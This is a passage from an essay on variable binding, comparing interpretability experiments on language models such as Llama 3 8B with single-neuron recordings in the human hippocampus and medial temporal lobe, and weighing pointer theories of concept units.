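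Relations need labels too, because a person may have been born in one city and live in another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they found a plane in which one direction tracked which person a city went with and another tracked which relation. "Berlin" lay at (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation. When they moved a city's activation to another part of this plane, the model became less likely to give that city as the answer. Disturbing activations in the plane made the model much less accurate, but disturbing them in random directions made little difference.

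These experiments are good evidence that language models bind things with combinations of many units. But the experiments used simple, repetitive texts, and binding a city to a person is only one part of reasoning.

### Where the labels come from

Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that the labels are a lucky result of training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what the labels depend on. They trained small networks on sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. Given one complete example, the network had to finish a second sequence with the same pattern.

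For each pattern, the researchers averaged the activations at the third token, which repeats either A or B. They then replaced one average with the other and counted how often the network switched to the answer for the opposite pattern. It almost never switched when trained on 200 examples and always switched when trained on 100,000. With 100 different tokens, it switched in 5% of cases when there were two patterns and in 95% when there were ten.

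Some networks gave correct answers without this mechanism. Li and Webb trained them on data in which each token always played the same role, so a network could succeed by remembering which tokens were As and which were Bs. These networks did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same kind, but those with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. A high score on sequences like the training data is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the general pattern.

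The network's design made little difference. A much simpler network without attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with each other, developed the same mechanism. Varied training data also led to binding labels in a second task. These results partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the architecture alone did not make the networks systematic. But they also show that varied experience can make a network systematic, and perhaps it does the same for people.

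### Inference in the hippocampus

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) looked for a general code of this kind in 17 patients with epilepsy. The patients saw four pictures and had to learn whether to press left or right for each. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A patient who understood this needed only one mistake to work out the new answers for the other three pictures. The researchers could compare sessions in which patients made this inference with sessions in which they did not.

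Suppose the hidden rule changes neurons' activity in the same way for every picture, for example by adding three impulses a second to one neuron and removing one from another. A program trained to recognise the rule from the neurons' activity for two of the pictures would also recognise it for the others. If each combination of picture and rule had its own neurons, training on some combinations would not help the program recognise the rule in a new one.

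In the hippocampus, the program could generalise in this way only in sessions when patients made the inference. The information about the rule was missing when they made errors. Verbal instructions between sessions could also bring about this generalisation. When the researchers left out the neurons that responded individually to the rule, the rest of the population still carried the rule in the same general form, which a search for single "rule neurons" would have missed. The experiment shows that the code and the inference occur together, but not that the code produces the inference.

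### A tie neuron that fires for a strawberry

Comparing two things also requires keeping one in mind while looking at the other. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, asked patients questions such as "Bigger?" and then showed them two pictures, one after the other. They found 61 concept neurons that each responded to one of the four pictures used and to questions that named the same thing.

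One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. When a strawberry appeared after the tie, the neuron fired again, but later than it would have fired for the tie. Of the 61 neurons, 33 behaved like this, with a delay of about 400 milliseconds. This later response disappeared when patients only had to count red crosses on the screen, and when they compared the strawberry with something other than the tie. Across the neurons, it was much weaker when patients compared the brightness of the pictures instead of what they showed.

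The neuron seems to have fired while the strawberry was on the screen because the patient was thinking about the tie. An experimenter who knew only what was on the screen might have concluded that the neuron responds to both ties and strawberries. The neuron did more than a detector does, since its activity depended on what the task required. But we still can't tell from that activity whether the tie was bigger than the strawberry, or even that the question was about size.

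Other neurons seem to carry information about the question. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients during the same kind of task. The picture affected the activity of 597 neurons and the question affected 200, with only 73 affected by both. Fifty neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a train when the question was about brightness. That is more than the three or so expected by chance, but far too few to suggest the brain relies mainly on a separate neuron for every combination.

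A program could identify the question from the firing of the context neurons 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 76% of the time on pictures it had not been trained on. These neurons resemble the separate units for "cat" and "asleep" that Evans's constraint seems to require. The result also fits Rey and colleagues' earlier finding that concept cells signal the person but not the story.

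The researchers suggest that the brain combines a picture and a question by activating picture neurons and question neurons together. In some patients, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment and continued after it, which might mean that connections had strengthened. The evidence comes from only six sessions in four patients.

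Neurons can link the parts of a thought just by being active together when there is only one question to remember, as there was in every trial. This wouldn't work for a black cat and a white dog, because the neurons for "black", "white", "cat" and "dog" would all be active together whichever animal was black. The results show that the human brain keeps the parts of a thought largely separate, but not how it binds several pairs of parts at once.

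### The unit as a pointer

Defenders of dedicated units can accept all of this. In their view, a cat unit only has to identify the concept, so that other parts of the system can look up what they need. It doesn't have to contain everything we know about cats or indicate which cat is asleep. Similarly, the word "cat" lets us refer to cats in any sentence, even though its letters contain no information about whiskers.

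John Hummel and Keith Holyoak built a model of reasoning by analogy on this principle in 1997. It has dedicated units for objects and for roles such as "chaser", and connects them to shared units for their features. When the model represents "the cat chases the dog", the units for "cat" and "chaser" fire together, and those for "dog" and "chased" fire together at a different moment. For "the dog chases the cat", the same four units fire in different pairs, so the timing indicates who is chasing whom and the cat unit means the same in both cases. Because each pair needs its own moment, the model can hold only a few pairs at once, a limit Hummel and Holyoak compared to that of human working memory.

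Dedicated units even have an advantage by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standards. The argument about turtles and Ferraris requires rabbits to be represented in exactly the same way in both premises. A dedicated unit does this automatically, while a distributed pattern may change somewhat with context.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga similarly think that concept cells lack details and act as pointers to knowledge stored across the neocortex. On this view, the Jennifer Aniston neuron does not encode that Aniston is an actress or a woman. Semantic dementia fits the idea that the brain stores knowledge separately from the cells that point to it. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their memory for events remains relatively intact, and the damage centres on the front of the temporal lobe rather than the hippocampus.

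*Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports a result that a pointer theory would predict. While patients read, neurons selective for a particular noun became active again at pronouns that referred to it. The word "she" doesn't resemble a face or a name, and it refers to different people in different sentences, so other processing must have identified whom "she" meant before the neuron fired.

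The pointer theory is a good answer to the claim that dedicated units can't take part in reasoning, but it leaves most of the explanation to other parts of the system. The connections or the neocortex would store the fact that cats are animals, and the binding would determine which cat is represented as asleep. An experimenter who finds a cat unit has perhaps found what the system uses to refer to cats, but still has to find out what the system can do with it.

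An experimenter could test this directly in a language model, using a story about a white dog that chases a black cat. At the word "dog", they would set the supposed pointer to the value it normally has at "cat", then ask about the white animal. If it really is a pointer, the model's answers should describe an animal that purrs but is still white and still the one chasing. Previous attempts to make a model write about Paris failed when they raised the activation of one unit, but succeeded when they added a feature direction. The pointer for "cat" in a language model may therefore be a direction across many units.
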